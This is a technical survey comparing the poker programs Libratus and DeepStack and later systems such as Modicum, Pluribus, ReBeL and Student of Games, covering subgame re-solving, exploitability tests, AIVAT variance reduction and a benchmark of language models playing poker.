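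Whenever the opponent bets three quarters of the pot, the program either translates the bet with the pseudo-harmonic mapping or solves a new subgame for the rest of the hand. The new subgame also leaves out further three-quarter-pot bets, so the program solves again if the opponent makes another. The table gives the program's exploitability. "Before the bet" marks the computation-heavy method from the section on Libratus.

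| Response to the missing bet | New subgame starts | Exploitability (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Action translation | no new subgame | 1,465 |
| Resolve | after the bet | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe | before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | after the bet | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | after the bet | 119.1 |

With translation, a perfect opponent can win more than the program would lose by folding every hand, even though the missing bet, three quarters of the pot, is halfway between two sizes in the program's strategy. Re-solving cuts the loss by a factor of about ten to twelve. Some of the remaining exploitability comes from the program being unable to make that bet, rather than from responding badly to it.

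Brown and Sandholm left chip stacks out of the test, so no player could run out of money. This made the test easier for translation in one respect. In real no-limit poker, rounding also causes errors in stack size, which can lead to significant losses because the right play can change sharply when a player is nearly all-in.

The paper on Libratus reports only three of these figures: 1,465 for translation, 148 for nested unsafe re-solving and 119 for nested safe re-solving. The unsafe subgame starts before the bet and the safe one starts after it, so the difference between 148 and 119 can't be attributed to safety alone. When Reach-Maxmargin also starts before the bet, its exploitability is 149.2, about the same as for unsafe re-solving. Resolve, the method closest to the one Libratus used, does no better than unsafe re-solving even when it starts after the bet.

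Nearly all of the improvement over translation therefore came from solving for the bet the opponent made, with the correct pot. Safety contributed little in this game. But the game was an easy case for unsafe re-solving, because every hand was distinct, so the blueprint had no errors from card abstraction, and only one bet size was missing. The same assumption about the opponent's range worked badly in the large two-round game. Unsafe re-solving also needs the larger subgame.

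### Libratus against Baby Tartanian8

Brown and Sandholm tested versions of Libratus in full no-limit hold'em against Baby Tartanian8, their 2016 program. Baby Tartanian8 had won that year's computer poker competition, beating the next two programs by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/hand. The ± figures here and in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/hand) |
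|---|---|
| Blueprint | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with postprocessing on the turn and river | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested re-solving, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knows | 59 ± 28 |
| Full nested re-solving | 63 ± 28 |

Postprocessing here means dropping low-probability actions. The versions that re-solve don't use it on the turn and river.

In the third test, Brown and Sandholm limited Libratus to bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction. Baby Tartanian8 relies on action translation to handle other bet sizes, so a win using them might have come from its rounding errors instead of better play by Libratus. Libratus still won by 59 mbb/hand. Brown and Sandholm call the comparison conservative because Baby Tartanian8 could still use bet sizes missing from Libratus's abstraction.

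If the tests used separate deals, the margin of error for the difference between two results is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Re-solving with familiar bets beat the plain blueprint by

$$59 - (-8) = 67, \qquad \text{with a margin of } \sqrt{28^2 + 15^2} \approx 32,$$

so the improvement is clear. It is also better than the blueprint with postprocessing, by 41 ± 35. The full version did only 4 mbb/hand better than the version with familiar bets, and the margin of error for that difference is about 40. Unfamiliar bet sizes may have helped Libratus a good deal against this opponent, or not at all. Measuring a difference of 4 to within 4 would take about a hundred times as many hands.

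Playing more hands would make these results more precise, but they still wouldn't measure exploitability. Postprocessing drops low-probability actions, which makes a program more exploitable, yet it raised the blueprint's result from −8 to 18, a gain about as large as its margin of error. A strategy can therefore do better in matches while becoming more exploitable, as Player 2's did in Coin Toss after unsafe re-solving.

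Baby Tartanian8 was also unlikely to expose flaws in the riskiest step of Libratus's play, the unsafe solve at the start of the turn. It came from the same laboratory, used a similar card abstraction and never adapted to Libratus, so its ranges were probably close to what Libratus assumed.

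## How do Libratus and DeepStack compare?

The table sets out the main design choices of the two programs.

| | Libratus | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solving starts | on the turn, or earlier if no more bets are possible | at its first decision |
| It re-solves again | after every bet or raise by the opponent | at every decision |
| Lookahead | to the end of the hand | to the end of the round before the turn, then to the end of the hand |
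| Source of the opponent's values | its last solution, which started from the blueprint's ranges | its last solution, with neural networks estimating later play |
| Card abstraction | only in the late rounds of the blueprint | in the networks, and for river hands when it solves the turn |
| Bet sizes when solving | a few, shifted at random by up to 8% each hand | two or three and all-in, always the same |
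| Off-tree bets before the turn | usually rounded to a nearby size | solved exactly |
| Gifts | added up over the hand | not added up |
| Hardware during play | 50 supercomputer nodes per game | one graphics card |

### What the methods share

When an opponent makes an off-tree bet, both programs limit each opposing hand to what it could have earned from its best alternative, but the teams justify this differently. Moravčík and colleagues rely on the lemma described earlier. Brown and Sandholm point out in a footnote that any value a hand gives up by making the bet is a gift, which they could add to the alternative payoff anyway. In the earlier example, the gift was the 50 chips that the three and two of diamonds gave up by betting 750.

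If an opponent's mistake lowers a hand's value by 50 chips, Libratus carries this gift over into later solves. DeepStack doesn't, because it takes its next values from the new solution, which already includes the loss. Brown and Sandholm count this as an advantage of Libratus, although using safely divided gifts helped only slightly in their tests.

From the turn onward, both programs solve to the end of the hand with a few bet sizes and no neural network. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) notes that every earlier program of this kind, including these two, used unsafe search at least in part. Libratus uses it when it first reaches the turn, and DeepStack uses it when it forces the opponent to enter the gadget game.

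Libratus and DeepStack therefore differ most in the first two rounds. Libratus has a detailed strategy for these rounds but may apply it to a slightly wrong bet size, while DeepStack uses the exact bet but relies on its networks to estimate the value of play after the current round. No published experiment directly compares these two sources of error.

### The matches against professionals

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
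|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7 November to 12 December 2016 | 11 to 30 January 2017 |
| Place | online | Rivers Casino, Pittsburgh |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Average hands per opponent | about 1,360 | 30,000 |
| Prize money | 8,750 Canadian dollars | 200,000 US dollars |
| Program's margin (mbb/hand) | 492 | 147 |

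Libratus's opponents were Jason Les, Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay (whose name Brown and Sandholm spell McCauley). Each was guaranteed $20,000. The remaining $120,000 was split according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four, so every hand could affect a player's pay.

Libratus's margin of 147 mbb/hand amounts to about 1.76 million chips. Treating the hands as independent gives a p-value of 0.0002, so luck alone would rarely produce so large a margin. Brown and Sandholm point out that the hands weren't strictly independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but they consider the victory unambiguous. Libratus also finished ahead of each player individually. Its margin over Kim, who did best of the humans, was only 29 mbb/hand, with an estimated standard error of 78, so the match doesn't show which of the two was better.

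The International Federation of Poker helped recruit DeepStack's opponents, who had to describe themselves as professional poker players when they registered. Moravčík and colleagues asked each of them to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three best who finished. Eleven players finished, one of them after the deadline.

DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220. Results for individual players were much less certain, because luck has a large effect over 3,000 hands. Even Claudico's loss of 91 mbb/hand over 80,000 hands in 2015 was only borderline statistically significant. Moravčík and colleagues therefore adjusted the results with a method called AIVAT.

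### How AIVAT removes luck

For each card dealt and each random choice the program makes, AIVAT compares the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened, then subtracts the difference, which it treats as luck. It also averages the result over all the hands the program might have held, because the opponent couldn't see the program's hand and would have acted the same way against any of them.

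*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) proves that these corrections average out to zero even if the estimated values are wrong, although bad estimates remove less luck. This is important because the estimates for the match came from DeepStack's own networks, which might otherwise have favoured DeepStack. AIVAT can't correct for luck in the professionals' random choices, since nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

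In *AIVAT*, Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT can cut the number of no-limit hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that it reduced standard deviation by 68% for a small abstraction-based program, equivalent to playing about ten times as many hands. Moravčík and colleagues report an 85% reduction using DeepStack's value estimates, equivalent to about 44 times as many hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the DeepStack match among the landmark uses of AIVAT.

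After the AIVAT adjustment, DeepStack's margin was 486 ± 40 mbb/hand. The average for the eleven players who finished was 394, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Martin Sturc, who won 515 mbb/hand in chips, but after AIVAT's correction for luck, DeepStack was ahead of him by an estimated 70 ± 119. Muskan Sethi had the largest loss, at 2,144 mbb/hand in chips and 1,009 after the correction.

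### Why the margins can't be compared

An equilibrium program's margin depends on the mistakes its opponents make, and DeepStack's margin varied widely between groups of opponents. The 22 players who didn't finish lost about 742 mbb/hand when the published results are weighted by number of hands, nearly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Among the players who finished, the six best lost 154 on average, close to Libratus's winning margin of 147. But choosing players by their results makes them look better than they are, so this doesn't show that the two programs were equally strong.

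Zarick and colleagues, including Noam Brown, reviewed the published records of DeepStack's hands and found that many of its opponents played far from the strategies that professionals consider sound and poker programs produce.

Libratus's opponents also had twenty days to find its weaknesses and could share what they learned. DeepStack's opponents played at most 3,000 hands each, and only three of the 33 could win any money, so those who started badly had little financial reason to keep playing carefully. These differences could easily explain a gap of more than 300 mbb/hand, even if Libratus was the stronger program.

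### Local best response

Because match results depend so much on the opponent, Moravčík and colleagues also tested how well DeepStack could withstand an attack. They used local best response (LBR), the test behind the earlier finding that abstraction-based programs could lose more than 3,000 mbb/hand. LBR is a program with full access to its target's probabilities. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat all private hands the target might hold as equally likely.
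2. After each of the target's actions, look up how often it takes that action with each hand, and update its range by Bayes' rule.
3. For each action in a short list, estimate the winnings if the target either folds at once or calls, and both players then check until the end.
4. Choose the action with the highest estimate, or fold if none is above zero.

Suppose the pot is 1,000 chips, nobody has bet yet in this round, and LBR's hand has a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 300 chips. If LBR bets 1,000, the target will fold 60% of the time. Against the hands that call, LBR's chance of winning is only 20%. The bet is therefore worth

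$$0.6 \times 1000 + 0.4 \times (0.2 \times 2000 - 0.8 \times 1000) = 440$$

chips, and LBR prefers it to checking.

LBR plays a legal strategy, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win on average. The table shows what LBR won per hand, in mbb, from three earlier programs and DeepStack, with 95% margins of error for DeepStack. In rounds where a row gives LBR no bets, it can only call or, in some cases, fold.

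| LBR's options | Hyperborean (2014) | Slumbot (2016) | Act1 (2016) | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | 721 | 522 | 407 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets on the turn and river | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes on the turn and river | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes on the flop | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | −602 ± 214 |

LBR lost to DeepStack in every version of the test. The version in the last row targets the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its networks. Moravčík and colleagues also changed the bets that DeepStack considers for its own next action, and LBR still lost by about 400 to 480 mbb/hand.

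### Why a failed attack proves little

If LBR wins 4,000 mbb/hand, the target has a serious weakness, but the target may still have one even if LBR loses. Lisý and Bowling give an extreme example in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. A player who always calls can lose about 50,000 mbb/hand to a perfect opponent, who waits until all the cards are dealt and then goes all-in with the better hands. But a version of LBR that can only fold or call just breaks even against this player.

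The program with no card abstraction, described in the section on Libratus, is a more realistic case. The attacking program, LBR, lost to it when limited to the bet sizes its target used, but won heavily when allowed 56. Neither version of LBR beat DeepStack, so DeepStack doesn't have that weakness, but it might have another that LBR wouldn't detect.

LBR can also do worse with more options. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won only 763 mbb/hand from Slumbot, compared with 3,763 when it had to wait until the turn to bet. It looks only one action ahead, so it tends to bet too much too early and makes its target fold before the pot has grown. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove DeepStack flawless, but conclude that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the one that beat the older programs.

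These papers report no LBR result for Libratus. The test is possible in principle, because each re-solve gives probabilities for all the program's hands at once. Lisý and Bowling estimate that testing $n$ bet sizes takes about $n+1$ times as much computation as ordinary play. That would be a lot of computation for a program that already needs a supercomputer.

### Stronger tests

Researchers have since developed better attacks. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced LBR's fixed rule for estimating later play with a neural network trained to beat the target. They tested the method on a simplified form of hold'em against strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player who acts at random, it found 98.9% of the possible winnings, while LBR found 64.6%. Against a player who always calls, LBR did better, finding 99.1% to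 the new method's 69%, because its assumption that nobody will bet again suits that opponent.

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines an attack with the kind of search DeepStack uses. The program searches to a limited depth and estimates the rest with a value function, but keeps the target's strategy fixed during the search. It needs no gadget game because the attacker knows the target's range. The method beat LBR in poker tests, and in full no-limit hold'em it won significantly more from Slumbot than the trained attack did.

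*OpenHoldem* (2020) describes another attack, in which a reinforcement-learning agent trains by playing repeatedly against the target. None of these papers reports a test on DeepStack or Libratus. LBR is still used for no-limit hold'em, for example in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026).

### What each team said about the other

Brown and Sandholm criticized the evaluation of DeepStack mainly because DeepStack's human opponents weren't specialists in the two-player game and nobody had shown that it could beat the best earlier programs. A university news story by Spice repeated both points when the Libratus paper appeared in December 2017.

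Moravčík and colleagues had already explained that they preferred LBR to matches between programs because a match can't distinguish an equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors from one that nearly always chooses rock, since the two tie on average. They also cite Slumbot and Act1, which were nearly even in direct play, although LBR won far more from Slumbot than from Act1. This is a good reason not to rely on matches alone, but LBR also has large gaps, and a match against a strong program would have added useful evidence. According to Brown and Sandholm, participants in the annual competition could use Baby Tartanian8 for such tests.

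Later evidence gives the criticism some support. Zarick and colleagues' version of DeepStack lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands, with a standard error of 40. They describe this as a considerable loss, but a 95% margin of error would be about 78, so the result is also compatible with a tie. Their version also had more accurate flop and turn networks than the original, and an additional network for the river. It won 536 mbb/hand against the version of LBR that only folds or calls.

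It is hard to rank programs by LBR alone. LBR won thousands of mbb/hand from the 2016 Slumbot and nothing from the DeepStack reimplementation, yet the reimplementation didn't beat Slumbot. Slumbot never tries to find an opponent's weaknesses, so it could not exploit any advantage that LBR's results would suggest. Its own flaws would make it lose chips only if the other program happened to play the right counter-strategy.

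In a brief note in the DeepStack paper, the Alberta team describes Libratus as re-solving only near the end of a hand and relying on abstraction before that. Elsewhere in the paper, the team says abstraction-based programs have massive flaws.

Brown and Sandholm answer that the early blueprint is detailed enough to keep rounding errors small, and that the self-improver fills in missing bets. Lisý and Bowling's results partly support this, because they attribute more of the older programs' exploitability to card abstraction than to missing bet sizes, and Libratus uses no card abstraction in its actual play. But rounding alone can make a program very exploitable, as it did for the tested program with no card abstraction, although that program had far fewer bet sizes than Libratus. Libratus hasn't had a similar test, so nobody knows how much a perfect opponent could gain from its early rounding.

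Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that DeepStack avoids this rounding.

### Who developed the method first?

Both teams say that they worked independently. Moravčík and colleagues write that Libratus's method resembles continual re-solving but was "developed independently". Brown and Sandholm write in their main paper that DeepStack's developers worked "independently and concurrently". Zarick and colleagues, including Brown, say the same.

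Each team also notes dates that put its own work first. In their paper on subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm say they posted a version online in 2016 and submitted it to a workshop that October. They add in a footnote that DeepStack used a similar technique "following our study". Moravčík and colleagues write that Libratus's match came after DeepStack's.

These statements are compatible. The October submission came before DeepStack's match, which began in November and ended a month before Libratus's started. DeepStack's paper appeared in *Science* in March 2017, and the main Libratus paper followed in December. The footnote says only that one came after the other, not that DeepStack's developers took the idea from Carnegie Mellon.

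The two teams also disagree over which program first beat humans. Moravčík and colleagues say DeepStack defeated professionals, while Brown and Sandholm called Libratus's win the first, "and so far only", victory over top humans. Both claims can be true, because DeepStack's opponents were professionals but not leading specialists in this form of poker.

### No direct match

None of these papers records a match between Libratus and DeepStack. The 2020 paper on reinforcement learning and search lists results against Slumbot, Baby Tartanian8, LBR and top humans. It gives a result for DeepStack only against LBR, and for Libratus only against Baby Tartanian8 and top humans, so the two have no opponent in common.

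An indirect comparison is possible but weak. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/hand, Baby Tartanian8 beat Slumbot by 12, and a reimplementation of DeepStack lost to Slumbot by 63. These margins can't simply be added to conclude that Libratus is well ahead, because one program can beat a second that beats a third and still lose to the third, as Timbers and colleagues warn. The comparison also relies on different versions of Slumbot and on a reimplementation rather than the original DeepStack.

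Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Libratus but not its code, because people play this form of poker for money. They also licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company that Sandholm founded. Outside researchers would therefore have to rebuild Libratus, including its blueprint, to stage a match against DeepStack.

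## How did later poker programs search the early rounds as well?

Libratus solves every subgame to the end of the hand, which takes too long in the early rounds, so it plays those from a blueprint. DeepStack stops its search at the end of the round, but solving the training examples for its networks took more than a million core hours. Later programs also stop their searches in the early rounds before the end of the hand, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the value of the rest of the hand.

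### Why one value per position is not enough

In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos use a version of rock-paper-scissors to explain the difficulty. The stakes double whenever either player picks scissors. In equilibrium, both players pick rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Player 1 picks first, in secret. The table shows what each choice earns Player 1 against four ways Player 2 might play.

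| Player 1 picks | Equilibrium mix | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose Player 1 searches one move ahead and uses equilibrium values for what follows, as a chess program would. Rock, paper and scissors are then all worth 0, so playing rock every time looks as good as the correct mix. The values are accurate only if Player 2 plays the equilibrium mix, and Player 2 has no reason to do that against someone who always plays rock.

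The 2018 method gives the opponent one more decision where the search stops. The opponent picks one of several strategies for the rest of the game, called continuation strategies, and the pick determines the values. In this example, the last three columns are the continuation strategies. If Player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, breaking even against all three requires

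$$p - 2s \ge 0, \qquad 2s - r \ge 0, \qquad 2r - 2p \ge 0.$$

Together these conditions give $r \le 2s \le p \le r$, so $r$, $2s$ and $p$ must be equal, and the only solution is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. With fewer continuation strategies, bad solutions can also satisfy the conditions. If Player 2 could choose only between the equilibrium mix and always playing rock, only the first condition would apply, and Player 1 could satisfy it by playing paper every time.

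The opponent has to make the same choice in all situations they can't tell apart. Otherwise, Player 2 could answer rock with paper and paper with scissors, and Player 1 would lose every game.

In poker, the opponent can choose a continuation strategy separately for each private hand and each way the round can end, so ten strategies at 100 such points allow 10^100 combinations. Brown, Sandholm and Amos prove that with enough continuation strategies, any solution to the shortened game is part of an equilibrium of the full game. If the search starts partway through a hand, the proof also requires a limit on what the opponent can earn with each private hand, as in safe re-solving. The proof uses the continuation strategies' values against an equilibrium strategy, but a real program has to use their values against its blueprint.

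### Modicum

Brown, Sandholm and Amos used the method in a two-player program called Modicum. Modicum uses its blueprint only to supply the values where a search stops, never to choose its actions.

Before the flop, Modicum searches to the end of the round and gives the opponent ten continuation strategies. The developers generated these one at a time. They started with the opponent's blueprint strategy, solved the first round, found a strong counter-strategy to the solution, added it to the list and solved again. All the resulting values fit in a 240-megabyte table.

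On the flop, the opponent has four continuation strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The folding version multiplies every folding probability by ten and rescales. If the blueprint folds a hand 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, this version folds it about 53% of the time. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, all four strategies would earn the opponent the same amount against the blueprint, because they mix the same equally good actions in different proportions. They would still earn different amounts at individual end points, which the search needs. Modicum estimates these values by simulating the rest of the hand. From the turn onward, it solves to the end of the hand, as Libratus does.

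The blueprint took 700 core hours and 16 gigabytes of memory, and Modicum plays on a four-core processor at an average of 20 seconds a hand. Its two opponents in the tests, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, play from precomputed strategies without search. Baby Tartanian8's strategy took about 2 million core hours and 18 terabytes of memory, and Slumbot's took about 250,000 core hours and 2 terabytes. The table gives Modicum's results in mbb/hand with 95% margins of error.

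| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per end point | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with continuation strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Continuation strategies improved the result against Baby Tartanian8 by 16 mbb/hand, with a margin of error of about 9. The gain of 12 against Slumbot could be luck, since its margin is about 17. The larger improvement, from −57 to −10, includes the benefit of solving the turn and river to the end, so it isn't all due to early search.

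One test measured exploitability in a version of hold'em that ends after the flop. The opponent opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, which was not in the program's tree. Searching with a single value per end point did worse than action translation. Using more values improved the result greatly, and with sixteen the program did nearly as well as if the bet had been in the tree from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

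Modicum's developers think it is probably weaker than Libratus, which beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/hand. But Modicum used less than 0.1% of Libratus's computing resources, and it never has to round an opponent's bet.

### Continuation strategies or a value network

Continuation strategies take less computation than a network like DeepStack's for two reasons. DeepStack has to query its network again in every iteration of CFR, while Modicum's values stay fixed during a search, so it needs to obtain them only once. Modicum's training examples also take less computation to produce. DeepStack's required equilibrium values for each situation, while Modicum's require only the value of each continuation strategy against the blueprint. Brown, Sandholm and Amos estimate that finding an equilibrium takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as finding a best response.

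They also trained a neural network to replace the simulations on the flop. It takes 34 numbers and returns four values, while DeepStack's network takes more than 2,000 and returns more than 1,000. With this network, Modicum finished ahead of Baby Tartanian8 by 2 ± 9 mbb/hand, so the two programs could be equally strong.

Modicum needs a reasonable blueprint for the whole game, and each search takes longer as the number of continuation strategies grows. A value network like DeepStack's covers any pair of ranges, so a program can use it even before anyone has a good strategy for the whole game.

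Continuation strategies can also help a program exploit weak opponents. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* replaces the opponent's list of strategies with a model of how that opponent plays. The search can then exploit mistakes the opponent makes after the lookahead ends, which a network that assumes perfect play would miss. In tests on poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents who make such mistakes.

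### Pluribus: six players

*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that continuation strategies also work outside two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm used them in Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus generally plays the first betting round from a blueprint that took eight days to compute, and searches from the flop onward. Where the search stops, every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses among several versions of the blueprint.

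Pluribus has no safety guarantee, for two reasons. First, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* lists its search method among those that are at least partly unsafe. Second, it plays games with more than two players. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and neither player can lose on average by using one. With six players, strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average if the others don't.

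Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals by more than 30 mbb/hand. It was designed for six players, so this margin can't be compared with those of Libratus or DeepStack.

### ReBeL: learning from its own searches

In 2020, Brown, Anton Bakhtin and two colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), which replaces the blueprint with a value network and a policy network that predicts a strategy. Both networks train on searches that the program runs while playing against itself.

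The method depends on converting a game with hidden cards into one without them. Suppose two players each get one card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. In the converted version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player holds. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card.

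The two games are strategically the same, as long as everyone in the first game knows everyone's strategy. But the second has no private information, so each position has a single value, as in chess. A position, called a public belief state, consists of what has happened in public and both players' ranges, which total 104 probabilities, one per card for each player. A move is a list of 156 probabilities, for three actions with each of 52 cards, so a program can't try the possible moves one by one as it would in chess. ReBeL uses CFR to find good moves.

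DeepStack's networks also estimate the values of public belief states, but they trained on randomly generated ones. The ReBeL paper compares this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. ReBeL generates its examples by self-play:

1. Start from a public belief state, at first the beginning of a hand.
2. Solve a limited lookahead with CFR, using the current value network where it ends.
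3. Save the resulting value of each hand as a training example for the value network. The strategies can serve as examples for the policy network.
4. Pick one iteration of CFR at random and use its strategies to move to a state at the end of the lookahead. Sometimes make one player act at random, so that the network also learns about unusual situations.
5. Repeat from the new state until the hand is over.

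The random iteration in step 4 trains the network on the unusual ranges that come up before CFR converges. The optional policy network gives CFR a better starting point.

ReBeL's developers compared training by self-play with training on random ranges, using a version of hold'em in which both players automatically check or call until the turn. With self-play, ReBeL became about as hard to exploit as a strategy computed with 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. DeepStack had avoided this failure by choosing its random ranges with some knowledge of poker and by grouping hands into clusters.

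### A safe search without a gadget game

ReBeL can compute both players' ranges during self-play because it has both strategies, but it doesn't have a real opponent's strategy. Using the opponent's range from its own solution instead would be unsafe re-solving, which can fail even when that solution is nearly exact.

ReBeL solves this by searching exactly as it did in training. It picks a random iteration of CFR, assumes that both players use that iteration's strategies, and acts accordingly. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, the resulting strategy may be to play rock every time, which is harmless if ReBeL arrives at it 40% of the time and the opponent can't tell when. The ReBeL paper proves that this gives a strategy close to equilibrium on average, provided the value network is accurate. ReBeL therefore keeps a safety guarantee without alternative payoffs or a gadget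 game. Resolve guarantees that the new strategy is no worse than the blueprint, but ReBeL's guarantee is different because it has no blueprint.

*Student of Games* points out that the search during play has to use the same algorithm as in training. The ReBeL paper, by contrast, says the result holds however the value network was trained, although its theorem assumes ReBeL's own training method.

The table compares results in full two-player hold'em, in mbb/hand. The ± figures are single standard errors, about half the size of the 95% margins mostly used in earlier sections.

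| Program | Against Slumbot | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Dong Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | not reported | 63 ± 14 | 29 ± 78 |
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 | 6 ± 3 | not reported |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | 9 ± 4 | 165 ± 69 |

ReBeL won far less from Baby Tartanian8 than Libratus did, and the gap is too large to be luck. It did better than Libratus against Kim, but over only 7,500 hands, and the difference of 136 has a standard error of about 104. These results don't show that ReBeL is stronger than Libratus. Its main advantage is that it needs much less knowledge of poker, though its developers still used typical bet sizes to limit it to nine actions at a time.

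ReBeL trained with varying stack and bet sizes, so it can play with any number of chips. If an opponent makes a bet that isn't in the tree, ReBeL adds it. It never took more than five seconds for a decision. Up to 128 machines, each with eight graphics processors, generated the training examples. The developers released their code for liar's dice but kept the poker code private, partly because people could use it to cheat.

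### Student of Games: a tree that grows

All the programs described so far fix their search depth in advance. *Student of Games* describes a program that starts with a small tree and enlarges it during the search. Its algorithm, growing-tree CFR, alternates between improving the strategies in the current tree and adding the positions that seem most relevant. The search can stop at any time, and it can look much further ahead along likely lines of play than along unlikely ones.

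One network supplies values and strategies for all stages of the game, whereas DeepStack has separate networks for different rounds. The program trains this network through self-play, using the results of finished games and of further searches. When a search uses the network's estimate for a position, the program may later search from that position and train the network on the result.

Student of Games keeps DeepStack's continual re-solving, including the gadget game, so its safety argument is close to DeepStack's. Its developers prove that the program approaches perfect play as computation increases and the network improves.

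The same program also plays chess, Go and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden. Nothing is hidden in chess and Go, so each range contains only one possibility and the same search still works. In two-player hold'em, the program beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available opponent at the time. It is less specialized than the poker programs, and its developers mainly wanted it to be general.

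### The strongest public opponent in 2026

The annual computer poker competition ended in 2018, and for several years Slumbot was the usual test for new programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which anyone can play against through a public interface. The company that owns it sells poker training tools and keeps its details secret. The company says that the program combines equilibrium-finding with deep learning, trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play, and computes its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands.

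Provost and colleagues had general-purpose language models play 5,000 hands each against it. The models received a text description of each situation and had no calculators or other tools. AIVAT, the method also used for DeepStack's matches, removed much of the luck from the scores. The table converts some of the scores to mbb/hand.

| Player | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 | 30 |
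| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −575 | 69 |
| Folding every hand | −646 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | 131 |

(Folding every hand loses a little less than the usual 750 because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.)

The best model lost about a quarter as much as a player who always folds, and luck could explain the small differences between the top three. OpenAI's models improved from −1,362 to −160 in less than three years. These scores date from March 2026 and probably understate how well language models can play now, because much stronger models have come out since.

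Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited hands about 2% of the time. The models also seemed to base their decisions only on the hand they held, not on the full range of hands they could have. For example, when GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its best hands, so an observant opponent would know it had one of them.

The scores understate the potential losses from such habits because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. The benchmark by Provost and colleagues detects actions that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy, but not good actions taken with the wrong frequency, so the models may be far more exploitable than their scores suggest.

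### Learning bet sizes without searching

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (September 2026) tests how well a program can play without any search. Its neural network trains by self-play and then plays directly from what it has learned, with no card abstraction or fixed list of bet sizes.

At each decision, the network gives probabilities for folding, calling, going all-in and five kinds of bet. Each kind of bet has a bell curve of possible sizes, measured as fractions of the pot. If the program picks a bet, it draws a size from that bet's curve and rounds it to a whole number of chips. The centres of the curves start out spread between a third of the pot and three times the pot, and training adjusts them along with the widths and the probabilities.

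In simple self-play training, players can keep cycling through the same strategies. For example, one player learns to play paper against rock, and the other responds with scissors. The developers prevent this by penalizing the network for moving too far from an earlier version of its strategy, and they periodically update the version used for comparison.

Unfamiliar bets were still a problem in early training runs. The network kept improving against older versions of itself while getting much worse against Slumbot. It had stopped trying some bets, so its responses to them had deteriorated. Part of the solution was to make it choose an option at random 1% of the time.

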